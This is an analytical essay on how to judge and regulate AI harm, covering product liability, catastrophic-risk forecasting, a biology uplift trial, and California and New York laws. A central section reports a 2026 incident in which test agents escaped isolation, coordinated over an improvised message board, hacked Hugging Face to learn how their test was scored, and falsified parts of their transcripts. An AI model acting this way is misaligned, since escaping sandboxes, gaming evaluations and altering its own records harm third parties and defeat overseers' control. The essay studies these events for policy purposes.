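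The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. If the product was defective and the injury is one that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume the defect caused it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

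In cases about chatbots and self-harm, much will depend on whether a court accepts that the injury is "typical" of the defect. That is a question of general causation, on which the evidence is still weak. A family could use chat records to show that the product encouraged suicide, and a court might well find that self-harm is the typical result of such encouragement. A court would find it harder to reach the same conclusion about a chatbot that only flattered the user.

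These rules assign responsibility according to who controls the product. A company that substantially modifies a product after its release is liable as a manufacturer, so a fine-tuner may be liable, along with the original developer if the developer's component was also defective. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from an update it controlled or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds a paid app on a volunteer's open-source model could be liable even though the volunteer would not be.

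The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has at its disposal, so a company that never recorded which version it was running might have nothing to hand over. Courts could relax the burden of proof when records are missing, but a clear duty to keep records would be more reliable.

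## Harms too rare or too large to wait for

Lawsuits compensate people after an injury, and a rate of harm only becomes clear after many injuries. This delay may be tolerable for a painkiller, since each injury affects one patient and the company can withdraw the drug, but it would not be for an AI system that helped someone start an epidemic.

The most serious objection to judging AI by observed harm is that it leads to action only after enough people have been hurt to measure the harm. Some harms would be so large or so hard to reverse that we shouldn't wait for even one to happen. A good record for earlier systems is also weak evidence about a new system that can do far more. If these points are right, observed harm can't be the only test.

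### How far the objection holds

Waiting for evidence works worst when harms are rare and huge. Suppose one technology kills 10,000 people a year in separate accidents, while another has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people at once. On average, both kill 10,000 people a year. The first technology's deaths would appear in the records within days, but the second would have a 90% chance of going ten years without killing anyone. By the same reasoning as for driverless cars with no deaths, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 1%.

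The first premise is therefore correct about observed harm, but it does not count against a standard that also covers expected harm.

The second premise is that some harms are both large and irreversible. Nobody can recall a spreading virus the way an agency can repay a benefit that its software wrongly refused. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former employees of the company who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These employees are well placed to notice problems, but the quotation doesn't include a probability.

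People who do give probabilities disagree widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of accurate predictions. The researchers asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, that range would mean an expected toll of 5 to 1,000 deaths.

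Enormous harms are possible, but it is much less clear how much benefit we should give up to avoid them. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If we delay a medicine by a year out of caution, some patients will die before it arrives.

The third premise is right about past safety, but past failures are more informative. A model that never broke out of a test may have been unable to, so its record is weak evidence about a more capable successor. If a model did break out, its developer has reason to expect that a more capable model trained similarly could too, unless someone has found and fixed the cause.

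Governments could ban blinding lasers before anyone used them in battle because doctors already knew what a laser does to a retina. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a new AI model that well, so a regulator has to rely more on near misses and experiments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. They ran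 code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, other credentials, and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

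Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the answer OpenAI's scoring program required, but they wrongly expected the program to check how they had got it.

The finding about motive is less certain than the break-in itself. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. Any standard that depends on a system's own logs would therefore need records that the system can't alter.

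The break-in was an incident because Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to repair its systems. It was also a near miss for something much worse. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that a similar breach could hit a bank or a hospital. Agents that disrupted a hospital's computers while looking for clues about a test could kill patients without meaning to.

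OpenAI had earlier warnings. By its own account, an agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and one of its teams noticed such access and some of the agents' messages in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared software system. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built a new board.

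OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it happened. OpenAI says its own security alert revealed the attack on July 19, but according to the state's complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In either case, OpenAI's monitoring was too slow to stop the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

### What tests of intent and effect would conclude

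Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The company was measuring dangerous abilities so that it could choose suitable safeguards. That is a good purpose, so OpenAI would pass a test based on the designer's purpose. It might fail if intent included knowingly taking a serious risk, because it chose to run capable hacking models with reduced safeguards.

Under a test based only on observed harm, the break-in would count as fairly minor. The published accounts describe stolen data and compromised computers but no injuries, so a regulator that ranked events by injury would place it below an ordinary car crash.

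Foreseeable harm is a better basis for judging this case, and it is central to California's lawsuit. The state sued on November 16, 2026, under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

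OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). If other companies have had similar failures, it may be unfair to sue only one of them. But the reply is a poor defence on foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified the danger, OpenAI could have prepared for it.

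OpenAI didn't need new tools to act on what its own staff had noticed in late May. It could make a stronger argument about hindsight for the warning signs it found in old training records after the attack, once it had improved its monitoring software using what the investigation had taught it. Those records showed that attempts to probe systems beyond the assigned task had become more common during one training run, as had unauthorised messages between agents. The company may not have had the tools to see these trends in June.

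The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is alarming, but we can't estimate the risk from it without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. Suppose none of 80 incidents seriously injured anyone. The true chance of serious injury per incident could still be nearly 4%, which would make a serious injury in another 80 incidents almost certain, or only one in 10,000, which would make one very unlikely.

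A better record would describe how each escape happened and what the agents could have reached. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such events and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Testing for harm before it happens

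Near misses are less useful for biological weapons. A person who used a chatbot to try to make a dangerous virus would probably hide the attempt, and a failed attempt might leave no trace. Researchers can instead test a foreseeable effect under controlled conditions, as Switzerland proposed for bullets by measuring how much energy they deposit. The closest counterpart for AI is a randomised trial.

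*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading AI models, with some safety filters switched off.

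Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the procedures, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers estimated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of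 detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People in the laboratory trial could also use o3, but a novice may not know what to ask it, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

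Experts also expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of how many participants would complete the core tasks:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
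| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. There were only 17 of them, so this ranking of the groups is uncertain.

A regulator should not use the trial to judge the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, so the real task would be harder. But they used chatbots from 2025, and newer systems can do more of the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can carry out some biological design work on their own and let experts test far more designs than before. A trial of novices would miss any extra danger from experts.

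The trial finished in August 2025, and the researchers published their results in February 2026. Developers can release several models in that time. Computer-based tests are fast enough to run on every new model, while laboratory trials show how well those tests predict what people can do. It would make sense for evaluators to use both and to give each laboratory result an expiry date.

### Catastrophe in law and company policy

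Lawmakers who want to prevent disasters can't base their definitions on a record of past ones. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have acted in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

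The Hugging Face break-in resembled the last two items on this list but was far too small to count as a catastrophe under the law. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the single-incident rule would keep those deaths from counting as a catastrophe, even though the total exceeds 50. The definition is therefore a poor guide to a system's total harm.

New York will use the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers should take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI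 Models* (2026). An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators lowered it to 50 to match California's law rather than on the basis of any measurement.

These figures resemble the SIrUS Project's limits, but Coupland based his on thousands of wounded patients, while the American figures describe how bad a future event would have to be. How likely the event must be is undefined, because "material" has no numerical threshold. One company might consider a risk of one in 10,000 material, while another might ignore anything below one in 100.

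AI companies make similar forecasts when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a similar threshold.

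Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where AI made no clear difference to completion of the core tasks. Anthropic's caution was still reasonable, because the company had to decide before the trial began, and even the finished trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. But a judgment that a model has crossed, or may have crossed, a capability threshold is a prediction about harm, so a company can follow its own policy and still overestimate or underestimate the danger.

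### Using incidents to correct forecasts

Nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to check a forecast of catastrophe. But a disaster usually requires several steps, and the early ones may happen often enough to count. For an agent that escapes from a test, a simple model would be:

P(disaster) = P(escape) × P(reaches a vital system, if it escapes) × P(mass harm, if it reaches one)

Suppose a company estimates these probabilities at one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 1,000, which multiply to a one in 100 million chance of disaster per test. The company then runs 200 tests and sees five escapes. If the probability of escape were one in 1,000, as the company estimated, the chance of seeing that many would be about two in a million, so that estimate is almost certainly wrong.

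The observed escape rate is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5.7%. Putting 2.5% into the formula raises the estimated chance of a disaster to about one in 4 million per test, 25 times the company's estimate. The other two probabilities are still guesses, and both could rise with a more capable model, so the calculation can show that the forecast was too optimistic but not that the corrected risk is safe to accept.

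Experiments can also correct forecasts. After the people Parry and colleagues surveyed learned the results of the laboratory trial, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but some of that agreement may be conformity, because they had seen one another's forecasts.

Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Companies could make the same kind of commitment by publishing, before a test, which results would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. This would make it harder for them to explain away an inconvenient result.

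After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its controls on internet access, built more isolated test environments and put more computing power into monitoring. These corrections are sensible, but OpenAI made them only after the attack on Hugging Face. A stricter policy would suspend similar tests after any unexplained escape until investigators found the cause. This would delay some research into dangerous abilities, including research that makes later models safer, but the delay seems worth accepting when the next escape could harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

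Outsiders can check such corrections only if they can see the incidents. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI describes its efforts to understand the problem as extensive and transparent. Without revealing security flaws, OpenAI could tell a regulator how many tests it ran, how many times its agents escaped, and how far they got.
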